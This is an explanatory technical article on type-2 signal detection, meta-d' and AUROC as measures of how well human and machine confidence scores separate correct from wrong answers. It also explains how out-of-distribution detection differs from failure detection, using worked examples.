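# Type-2 signal detection and meta-d' applied to machine confidence scores

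## Type-1 and type-2 judgments, confidence and ROC curves

Type-2 signal detection is a family of methods for measuring how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. Psychologists developed it for people who make a simple judgment and then rate how sure they are, and use it to study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Its best-known measure, meta-d' (read "meta-d-prime"), accounts for how well the person did at the task itself. Engineers who build image classifiers and language models similarly need to know whether the confidence-like scores their systems produce are higher for correct outputs. They usually report AUROC, which rests on the same mathematics as the psychologists' ROC curves.

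### One trial, two judgments

An observer watches a cloud of dots drift across a screen, presses a key for "left" or "right", and then presses another to rate confidence as high or low. The first key press is a response to the type-1 task, which concerns the stimulus. The second is a response to the type-2 task, which concerns whether the first response was correct. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, treat both as discrimination problems, in which the observer tells leftward from rightward motion in the type-1 task and correct responses from errors in the type-2 task.

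Suppose the experimenter shows 100 clouds moving right and 100 moving left, in random order. One direction has to be labeled the "signal". The choice is arbitrary, and this example uses rightward motion.

| Motion shown | Observer answers "right" | Observer answers "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Rightward (100 trials) | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| Leftward (100 trials) | 30 false alarms | 70 correct rejections |

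The hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.30. Percent correct (75% here) would be the obvious summary, but it mixes the observer's ability to tell the directions apart with the observer's readiness to answer "right". Signal detection theory gives each its own number:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% lies below one standard deviation above the centre. For this observer, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so the type-1 sensitivity, d', is about 1.37 and the criterion, c, is about −0.16. The negative criterion means the observer leans slightly towards "right".

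The formulas can be pictured with two bell curves. Each cloud of dots produces internal evidence in the observer, a single number x that tends to be higher for rightward motion. Noise makes x vary from trial to trial, so its values form a bell curve centred at −d'/2 over many leftward trials and another centred at +d'/2 over many rightward trials. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so d' is the distance between their peaks. The observer answers "right" whenever x exceeds c, which is drawn as a vertical line. The area under the rightward curve to the right of this line is the hit rate, and the area under the leftward curve to the right of it is the false-alarm rate. Because the curves overlap, no choice of c eliminates all errors.

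If the experimenter now fines the observer heavily for incorrectly answering "right", the observer becomes more cautious about giving that answer and moves the criterion to c = 0.5. With d' still at 1.37, the hit rate drops to about 0.57 and the false-alarm rate to about 0.12. Accuracy falls from 75% to 73%, although the observer sees the dots as well as before.

The standard model of confidence adds two lines, one on each side of c. The observer reports high confidence when x lies outside these lines and low confidence when x lies between them, so the same x determines both the decision and the rating. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) sets out this model in full. The model also assumes that the two curves have equal width, which Barrett and colleagues consider a safer assumption for a choice between two stimuli than for a choice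 between "present" and "absent".

The type-2 outcomes borrow the type-1 vocabulary. Of the 200 responses above, 150 were correct and 50 were wrong. Suppose the ratings came out like this:

| Type-1 response | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (150) | 90 type-2 hits | 60 type-2 misses |
| Wrong (50) | 15 type-2 false alarms | 35 type-2 correct rejections |

The type-2 hit rate is 90/150, or 0.60, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is 15/50, or 0.30. A correct "left" response with high confidence is a type-2 hit, even though the same trial counts as a correct rejection in the type-1 table. Maniscalco and Lau point out that a sensible observer in a two-choice task always picks the answer that seems more likely, and so should always think the chosen answer is more likely right than wrong. "Low confidence" therefore means that the response fell short of a standard the observer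 set privately, not that the observer thinks it was wrong, and another observer may set a different standard.

### What an ROC curve shows

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate together make one point on a graph, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical. The points possible at one level of sensitivity form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the bottom-left corner, where the observer never answers "right", to the top-right, where the observer always does. Changing the payoffs or making one stimulus rarer can shift the observer's criterion, and so their bias, which moves the point along the curve. At d' = 0 the curve is the straight diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate. As d' grows, the curve bows towards the top-left corner.

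The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a random member of the positive class has a higher score than a random member of the negative class, with ties counting half. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses this interpretation for classifiers. A value of 0.5 means that the score carries no ranking information, and 1.0 means that every positive outranks every negative. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the area is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution (the inverse of z), so the observer with d' = 1.37 has a type-1 area of about 0.83. The ranking definition doesn't assume normal distributions, so it suits machine scores with a distribution of any shape.

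When the two classes are a system's own correct and incorrect responses, the area under the ROC curve is called AUROC2, the type-2 version. For example, suppose someone answers five questions and rates their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The three correct answers get ratings of 4, 3 and 2, and the two wrong ones get 3 and 1. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher rating in four, the ratings tie in one, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in one. A tie counts as half, so AUROC2 is (4 + ½)/6, or 0.75.

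### Sensitivity, bias and calibration

AUROC2 is meant to measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect responses. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from metacognitive bias, the overall tendency to give high ratings whether or not the response is correct. A third property, calibration, is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being correct. It only makes sense when the ratings are probabilities, such as 70%, because a rating of "4 out of 4" does not specify an expected success rate.

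A perfectly calibrated system can still have no type-2 sensitivity. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a hypothetical model A that gives 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is therefore tied, so AUROC2 is exactly 0.5 and the confidence doesn't help identify the 10% of answers that are wrong. The paper's hypothetical model B gets 80% right and gives 95% confidence when it is correct and 60% when it is wrong, so its confidence identifies every error.

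Model A does better on expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration in machine learning. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The Brier score, an older measure from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The values of both measures below are calculated from Cacioli's numbers.

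| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 88% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| AUROC2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model B has the better Brier score because the score depends on both calibration and resolution. Fleming and Lau give the standard decomposition, in which the score equals the variance of the outcomes plus a calibration penalty minus resolution. Resolution increases as success rates differ more between confidence levels. Model A has no penalty and no resolution, so its score equals the outcome variance. Model B's resolution equals the outcome variance, so its score equals its calibration penalty of 0.074.

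Changing the bias shows how separate the three properties are. If model A gave 70% on every question, its calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.20, but its AUROC2 would stay at 0.5. Model B is overconfident by 8 points on average. Subtracting 8 points from every rating makes its average confidence match its accuracy, but its calibration error gets worse (about 0.21) because its ratings for correct answers were already too low. Its AUROC2 remains 1.0 because subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking.

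A single overall self-assessment shows none of this. If a person rates their memory 8 out of 10 and then does badly on a test, they could be reluctant to give low ratings in general or unable to tell which of their memories are wrong. Fleming and Lau's solution is to collect a judgment on every trial.

### Where the measures came from

Experimenters had been asking for confidence since the nineteenth century, but signal detection theory arose at MIT and the University of Michigan in the early 1950s (Ashby and Wenger, 2023, *Statistical decision theory*). The "type 2" label for judgments about one's own responses comes from Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner, who distinguished two types of ROC curve in 1959.

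Memory researchers mostly used other measures. In 1984 Nelson recommended a correlation called gamma, which compares the same pairs as AUROC2 but leaves out ties. In the five-question case above, gamma is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. Barrett and colleagues cite Masson and Rotello's count that half of 64 metacognition articles from 2000 to 2008 followed Nelson's advice. Masson and Rotello also found in simulations that gamma changes with the tendency to give high or low ratings, so a difference in gamma between two groups may come from a difference in this bias.

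Consciousness researchers wanted a measure free of response bias because a person who reports low confidence, or denies having seen anything, may lack the experience or may only be cautious about claiming it. If caution affects the measure, an experimenter can mistake a cautious observer for one who perceives without awareness.

Researchers calculated a measure called "type-2 d'" by putting the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates into the d' formula. For the observer of the dots, it is 0.25 + 0.52, or about 0.78. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, but Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore showed in 2003 that correct and incorrect trials don't have that shape. In the picture above, the correct "right" responses are the part of the rightward curve beyond the line at c, and a bell curve with one side cut off is no longer a bell curve. As a result, type-2 d' changes with bias, which it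 was meant to avoid.

Galvin and colleagues also showed that AUROC2 depends on type-1 sensitivity and the type-1 criterion, which together determine an ideal observer's entire type-2 ROC. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) inverted that result in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* and introduced meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

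### The scores that machines supply

A machine does not press a key to rate its confidence, so the researcher must choose a number to use as the rating. Four kinds of confidence score or related measure are common.

The last step of a typical classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores for the candidate labels into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest number. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this largest softmax probability as a baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. One of their results, now a decade old, illustrates sensitivity without calibration. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the largest probability averaged 86% for the images their network got wrong, which is far too high as a stated chance of being correct. But correct classifications tended to score even higher, and the AUROC for telling them apart from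 errors was 0.97.

Token log-probability belongs to language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each. Cacioli takes the logarithm of each token's probability and averages over the length of the answer:

score = (1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores about −0.34. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so dividing the sum by L keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. Cacioli describes the result as a measure of fluency, which reflects both the quality of the answer and the model's general habits of wording. One can still test whether the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

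Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes out on request. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models to answer a question and then give an integer between two bounds, the lower for no confidence and the upper for absolute certainty. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. This crowding matters for AUROC2 because each correct answer at 100 ties with each wrong answer at 100, and a tie counts as only half a point. The coarsest request is for a yes or no. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the question "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and defines the hit rate as the share of "Yes" responses when the model's type-1 answer was correct, and the false-alarm rate as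 the share when it was incorrect. This gives only a single point on the ROC graph, rather than the curve a graded score would give.

A novelty score rises as an input looks less like the model's training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel built one by adding a component that learned to reconstruct the network's input, and used the quality of the reconstruction to judge whether an example was abnormal. Reversing the score's sign makes it run in the same direction as confidence, but it still measures how familiar the input is rather than whether the model's answer is correct. For example, a strange photograph of a dog can get a high novelty score even when the model correctly labels it "dog".

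## What out-of-distribution and failure-detection AUROC scores each measure

Machine-learning papers report AUROC for two uses of a confidence score. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, AUROC measures how well the score separates inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it. In failure detection, also called misclassification detection, it measures how well the score separates the model's wrong outputs from its right ones. Even if the same score from the same network has an AUROC of 0.95 on both tasks, the two values measure different quantities because researchers sort the inputs into different classes before computing the area. The failure-detection value is AUROC2, and the OOD value is a type-1 score.

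### The classes behind each number

If s is a score that should be higher for inputs the model can handle, the two areas are:

OOD AUROC = P(s(familiar) > s(unfamiliar)) + ½ P(tie)

Failure AUROC = P(s(correct) > s(wrong)) + ½ P(tie)

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the formulas for both AUROCs for an image classifier in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and point out that the formulas differ only in the label on each input.

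In OOD detection the experimenter supplies the label, usually according to the dataset an input came from. If a classifier of animals receives a photograph of a house number, the photograph counts as unfamiliar whatever the classifier answers. In fact, an OOD detector doesn't need a classifier at all. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives the best possible novelty score, which is the likelihood ratio

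p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

The best novelty score for an input x is how much more probable x is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one. Neither probability depends on a model's answer, so replacing the classifier with a worse one would not change this score or its AUROC. The replacement would change which answers are wrong and therefore the failure-detection AUROC.

OOD detection is a type-1 task, like deciding whether a faint light is present. It is more like reality monitoring, in which a person judges whether an experience came from the world or from imagination, than like rating confidence in an answer. In a type-2 version, the system would also have to declare each input familiar or unfamiliar, and the researcher would test whether its confidence separated the right declarations from the wrong ones.

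In failure detection, the label records whether the system's own answer was correct. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses failure-detection AUROC for a classifier working outside the hospital that supplied its training data. Among images from the new hospital alone, every input would have the same OOD label, so OOD AUROC would be undefined. Failure-detection AUROC is defined as long as the classifier gets some images right and others wrong.

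Some benchmarks combine error detection and OOD detection. They mix familiar and OOD inputs and treat every OOD input as an error, so the score has to rank correctly classified familiar inputs above everything else. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) interprets a low score as a sign that one shouldn't trust the sample, whether because it is OOD, because an attacker manipulated it, or because the model misclassified it. Combining the two tasks is useful in practice because a system such as a self-driving car has to detect failures in its vision system whatever their cause. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, calls joint detection "the ultimate practical objective".

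| Measure | Should score high | Should score low | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD AUROC | All familiar inputs | OOD inputs | Where the input came from |
| Failure AUROC (AUROC2) | Correctly answered inputs | Wrongly answered inputs | Whether the answer was right |
| Mixed AUROC | Correctly answered familiar inputs | Wrongly answered familiar inputs and all OOD inputs | Both |

### Two scores that trade places

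Suppose a classifier answers 100 familiar inputs, 90 correctly and 10 wrongly. A researcher adds 100 out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from classes the classifier has never seen and tries two scores on all 200.

Score A gives every familiar input a higher value than every OOD input. Its values are random among the familiar inputs, so it can't be used to identify which of them were answered wrongly. Score B ranks every correctly answered familiar input above every wrongly answered one. It also ranks the OOD inputs above the wrongly answered inputs, mixed evenly among the correctly answered ones.

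| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD AUROC | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Failure AUROC, familiar inputs only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mixed AUROC | 0.955 | 0.545 |

Under score B, familiar inputs that the model gets right (90%) score higher than an OOD input half the time, and those it gets wrong (10%) never do. B's OOD AUROC is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, which is below chance even though B ranks every mistake on familiar inputs below every correct answer. The mixed AUROC compares the 90 correct inputs with the 10 wrong ones and 100 OOD inputs together. Under score A, a correct input scores higher than all 100 OOD inputs and, on average, half of the 10 wrong ones, so the mixed AUROC is 105/110. Under score B, a correct input scores higher than all 10 wrong ones and, on average, half of the OOD inputs, so it is 60/110.

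The same arithmetic works for any score. Let a be the model's accuracy on familiar inputs, and let e be the wrong familiar inputs as a share of everything the mixed benchmark treats as a failure. If P includes half of any ties, then

OOD AUROC = a × P(correct > OOD) + (1 − a) × P(wrong > OOD)

Mixed AUROC = e × AUROC2 + (1 − e) × P(correct > OOD)

In the example, e is 10/110, so AUROC2 has only 9% of the weight in the mixed AUROC. The researcher set that weight by adding 100 OOD inputs. With 10 OOD inputs, scores A and B would both have a mixed AUROC of 0.75, and with two, B would have 0.92 and A 0.58. A mixed AUROC is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the proportions of errors and OOD inputs.

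The last term of the OOD formula rewards a score for ranking wrong answers to familiar inputs above OOD inputs, which doesn't help anyone who wants to catch errors. A score that gives one high value to every correct answer and one low value to everything else is ideal for deciding which outputs to trust, and its failure and mixed AUROCs are both 1.00. Its OOD AUROC is only 0.95, because the 10 misclassified familiar inputs tie with the OOD inputs. Jaeger and colleagues object to this reward and propose leaving misclassified familiar inputs out of tests with new classes, so that only P(correct > OOD) is measured.

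### Unfamiliar inputs that have a right answer

Counting every OOD input as an error makes sense only if the model can't classify it correctly. This holds for a new-class shift, in which the inputs belong to none of the categories the model can choose from. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. It will always be wrong about a meerkat or a house number, but it could be right about an ape of a breed missing from the training images.

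The ape is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label is still one the model can give. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples, such as adding noise to images or moving from handwritten to typed characters. Models often cope with such changes. In one test by Jaeger and colleagues, on the BREEDS dataset, a vision transformer correctly labelled 97.9% of ordinary test images and 75.9% of images from unseen subtypes of the same classes. A perfect OOD detector would flag all the images from unseen subtypes, including the roughly three quarters that the transformer labelled correctly. A mixed benchmark that treated all of them as errors would mislabel those correct answers.

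*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that a monitor that blocks unfamiliar inputs makes a system less available when it blocks inputs the model would have handled correctly, and less safe when it lets through familiar inputs the model gets wrong. If the unfamiliar inputs all belong to new classes, the model can't classify any of them correctly, so blocking them loses no correct answers, but the monitor still lets through errors on familiar inputs.

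Covariate shifts also make the OOD label debatable. Photographs in any training set already vary in brightness and sharpness, so there is no obvious point at which blur makes a photograph OOD. It is usually easier to decide whether the classifier named the animal correctly.

### One softmax score for both jobs

Hendrycks and Gimpel first paired the two tasks, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection". They tested their softmax baseline on both tasks, using images, text and speech. The table gives some of their results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

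| Training data | AUROC for the model's own errors | OOD inputs | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | Random noise | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | Random noise | 0.88 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | 0.89 | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | 0.96 | Tweets | 0.80 |
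| *Wall Street Journal* text | 0.96 | Weblogs | 0.61 |

On the photographs, the two AUROC scores stay within a few points of each other, but the text results show that they don't measure the same ability. One network was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label each word's part of speech. Its softmax score picked out its mistakes very well but barely separated newspaper text from weblogs. The network's largest probability averaged 93% for words from the weblogs and 71% for the newspaper words it mislabelled.

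Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs are unusually close to the training data. The OOD AUROC of 0.61 may also not reflect a failure of confidence because every word in the weblogs has a correct part-of-speech label, which the network could have found. If it labelled most words correctly, its high probabilities were justified even though they lowered the AUROC, whereas if it labelled many wrongly, it was overconfident. The AUROC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't take into account whether the labels were correct.

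Their paper is inconsistent about which familiar inputs enter the OOD comparison. The general description of the method mentions only correctly classified inputs, while the section on images mentions the whole test set. The proportions in their results fit the correct-only version better. Both CIFAR test sets contain 10,000 images, yet familiar images make up 49% of the CIFAR-10 comparison with noise and 43% of the CIFAR-100 comparison. Dropping each network's errors (5% and 21% of images) would produce roughly that difference if both comparisons used the same number of noise images. If only correctly classified images were used, the OOD column for images shows P(correct > OOD) rather than the OOD AUROC as defined above. By the formula for OOD AUROC, the choice could shift the CIFAR-100 figures by at most 0.21.

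### Testing OOD scores on errors

By 2022, separate groups of researchers were working on OOD detection, misclassification detection and two related problems, each with its own tests. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that many papers in all four areas began with the same aim, to catch a classifier's errors before they did harm. OOD researchers, however, tested whether their methods could tell that an input came from a different dataset. To see how much this mattered, the team ran scores from all four areas on six image datasets, using convolutional networks and vision transformers. The tests covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes, and new classes.

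One of the strongest OOD methods at the time was the Mahalanobis distance. It uses the network's features, the numbers computed for an image just before assigning a label, rather than the softmax probabilities. Researchers compute the average features of each class from the training images. For a new image, they measure the distance from its features to the nearest class average, adjusting for how the features normally vary together, and treat a short distance as high confidence.

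The distance to the nearest class average should work well for detecting an image unlike anything in training, but it can miss classification errors. An image that could be either a wolf or a husky may lie close to the averages of both classes, so its nearest distance is short even though the label is uncertain. The softmax score drops for such an image because the probability is split between the two labels.

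The transformer results, given here as AUROCs, largely fit this reasoning. The team left errors on familiar classes out of the new-class rows, so those rows show P(correct > OOD).

| Training data | Test | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Own errors on ordinary images | 0.903 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-100 | Own errors on corrupted images | 0.873 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.897 | 0.947 |
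| BREEDS | Own errors on ordinary images | 0.943 | 0.852 |
| BREEDS | Own errors on unseen subtypes | 0.782 | 0.634 |
| iWildCam | New classes held out of training | 0.861 | 0.713 |

On CIFAR-100, the ranking of the scores reverses between detecting errors and detecting new classes. This reversal is not a general rule. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs (last row), the Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax even on new classes, which it was supposed to be good at detecting.

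The CIFAR-100 results also show how the mix of images in a benchmark could determine which score does better. The transformer misclassified about 760 of 9,000 familiar images, and TinyImageNet supplied 10,000 more images. With these counts, the formula for the mixed AUROC gives about 0.94 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.90 for softmax. With fewer than about 1,100 TinyImageNet images, softmax would have had the higher AUROC.

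Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the newer methods beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures. The baselines were best or close to best on every ordinary test set and on every shift except new classes. The comparison used the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate among the remaining answers as the least confident ones are progressively discarded. They preferred this measure to AUROC because it also reflects the model's accuracy, whereas comparing AUROC2 between models with different errors raises its own problems.

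They also found that the precision at which confidence scores are stored could lower the failure AUROC. Computers often store numbers at 32-bit precision, which rounds a probability very close to 1 up to exactly 1. For the CIFAR-10 transformer, this rounding occurred in 82% of cases and created many ties between right and wrong answers. The failure AUROC was 0.86 at 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit precision. Earlier comparisons that used the rounded values on similarly confident models may have made softmax look worse than it is.

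### Uncertainty about the label and about the source

Jaeger and colleagues (2022) argue that the OOD label is the wrong target for people who want to catch errors. Li and colleagues accept that label as the target but argue that scores from ordinary classifiers are unsuited to predicting it. The two arguments are compatible, despite seeming opposed, because both distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the training distribution.

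Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If a feature of the airplane resembles one that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can label the airplane a cat or a dog with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested a similar case by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

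Many photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, show several objects that each have their own label, which makes networks less confident about them. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, softmax and similar scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Low confidence was a reasonable sign that the chosen label might be wrong, but it did not reliably indicate that the photograph came from a new class. This is a milder form of the pattern in score B.

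Another reported measure is the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, this share averaged over 60% for softmax and related scores.

Better features would help, but perhaps not enough. To estimate the limit, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and OOD images, whereas ordinary detectors aren't trained on both. Even with the largest model they tried, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on new classes similar to those in ImageNet. It is somewhat too strong to call this shortfall irreducible, as they do, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. Their broader claim that no easy fix exists also needs some qualification, since they find that training on more varied data generally improves OOD detection.

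Researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by using several networks at once. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, describe the standard calculation. It uses entropy, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when the probability is evenly spread:

knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

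Suppose two networks choose between "cat" and "dog". For a blurry animal, both give each label 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each network's own prediction, so the difference, which measures the networks' disagreement, is 0. For an airplane, one network gives 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "dog". The average prediction is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. Only the disagreement differs between the two images. One would therefore expect disagreement to be good at detecting OOD inputs, and the entropy of the average prediction to be good at detecting errors on both kinds of input.

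The experiments in 2022 didn't support this. Jaeger and colleagues imitated a group of networks by running one network 50 times with different parts randomly switched off. For the CIFAR-100 transformer with TinyImageNet as new classes, disagreement between runs had an AUROC of 0.923, while the average entropy of the individual runs, which should reflect ambiguity rather than novelty, had an AUROC of 0.937. Random switching may be a poor substitute for training networks separately, so the result counts against this way of measuring disagreement more than against the idea. Li and colleagues object to the idea itself, because with unlimited familiar data all the networks would make the same predictions and their disagreement would vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

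Training a classifier to detect new classes can make its other predictions less accurate. Outlier exposure, a common technique, trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels when given examples of unfamiliar images. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved the detection of most new classes, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%. An OOD AUROC would reflect the improved detection but not the additional wrong answers.

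### Benchmarks that report both

A few recent studies measure the component comparisons separately. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applies 21 OOD detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained in different ways. It reports how well each score separates correct from wrong answers on familiar inputs, and how well it separates each of those groups from OOD inputs. These are the three probabilities in the formulas above. The softmax score was highly sensitive to correctness, as a type-2 measure should be.

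Reporting the parts separately matters because a more accurate classifier can raise the OOD AUROC without any improvement in the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that every detector it tested was much better at telling OOD inputs from correctly classified images than from misclassified ones, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Suppose a detector has a P(correct > OOD) of 0.95 and a P(wrong > OOD) of 0.60. Its OOD AUROC is 0.845 on a model with 70% accuracy and 0.93 on a model with 95% accuracy, although both probabilities are unchanged.

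More accurate models don't always have better OOD scores. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, OOD detection performance, averaged over all the detectors, first rises with accuracy and then falls. A detector's performance depends on how it interacts with the way the network was trained, so researchers can't predict it from accuracy alone.

Other recent work also finds that a method can be good at OOD detection without being good at failure detection, though much of it summarizes earlier experiments. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did relatively poorly on failure detection. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from the literature that elaborate scores rarely beat simple softmax-based ones at finding errors. It also cites a medical-imaging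 benchmark in which no score was best in every setting.

Researchers still use the terms "OOD detection" and "failure detection" inconsistently. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) introduces OOD detection as a way to flag wrong predictions that a network makes with high confidence, which others describe as the purpose of failure detection. In its results, the ranking of detectors changes with the dataset, the network and the training method, so one shouldn't expect one detector to be best in every setting. The best detectors also change with the distance of the OOD images from the training data. At some distances they are based on the margin between competing labels, and at others on the geometry of the features.

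*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that testing on familiar and OOD inputs together is more realistic, and observes that most current metrics still treat them separately. A joint test is closer to what a deployed system faces, but it requires an assumption about how often the system will receive OOD inputs. In a mixed AUROC, the weight e represents that assumption.

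## Collecting the trials and computing the type-2 ROC

A type-2 analysis needs three entries for every trial: a response, a confidence score, and a label for whether the response was correct. With human observers, collecting all three takes a few seconds. In *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020) showed participants a face for 16.7 milliseconds, asked whether it was upright or upside down, and then asked how clearly they had seen it, on a four-level scale. The experimenters knew the face's orientation, so they could label each response. Clarity is not the same as confidence, since someone can see a face dimly and still be sure of its orientation, so AUROC2 here measures how well reported visibility separates correct responses from incorrect ones.

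Researchers often collect a machine's confidence scores and correctness labels in separate steps, so a trial's score and label can end up describing different things. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) require both to refer to the model's own answer to the same question. Researchers can easily break this rule by looking up the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's answer. In Kim and Kang's tests, that substitution lowered the average score by 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 1.

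### Choosing a confidence score

For an image classifier, softmax is the obvious first choice of confidence score. It needs no extra computation, it comes from the same raw scores that determine the label, and it takes so many values that ties are rare unless rounding creates them.

Token log-probability has similar advantages for language models if the researcher can access the probabilities, but it depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang took the answers of five open models on four sets of questions and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average AUROC2 was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and the probability that it was right. The models' stated probabilities had an AUROC2 of 0.702 for the same answers, so stated confidence looks better than token probability measured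 after the bare question, but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt.

Most of this change came from the instructions. With a prompt that asked only for a short guess, token probability was already slightly ahead. One likely reason is that a chat model tends to reply to a bare question in full sentences, so the probability of a two-word answer after such a question reflects phrasing habits more than knowledge. When the score will decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring the answer's probability under the prompt that produced it.

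Verbalised confidence can be collected even when the model's probabilities are hidden, and it is the closest match to a human rating. However, it clusters at round numbers and depends on how the model is asked. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports 331 cases in which a language model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence level when given a list of categories. The two requests also differed in wording, so the number format may not be the only cause.

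A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict correctness from a model's internal activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common linear form:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w holds a learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) trained such probes on 2,000 numerical problems, of which the model solved 1,600. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best probe reached an AUROC2 of 0.93 in cross-validation, which tests a probe on problems left out of its training.

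That value is high, but the probe used correctness labels, which softmax and stated confidence do not. It may also have learned mainly which problems are hard. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe with a text-only classifier. For the smaller of its two models, the probe's AUROC2 was 0.81 and the text classifier's was 0.78, so reading the activations raised AUROC2 by only about 0.035.

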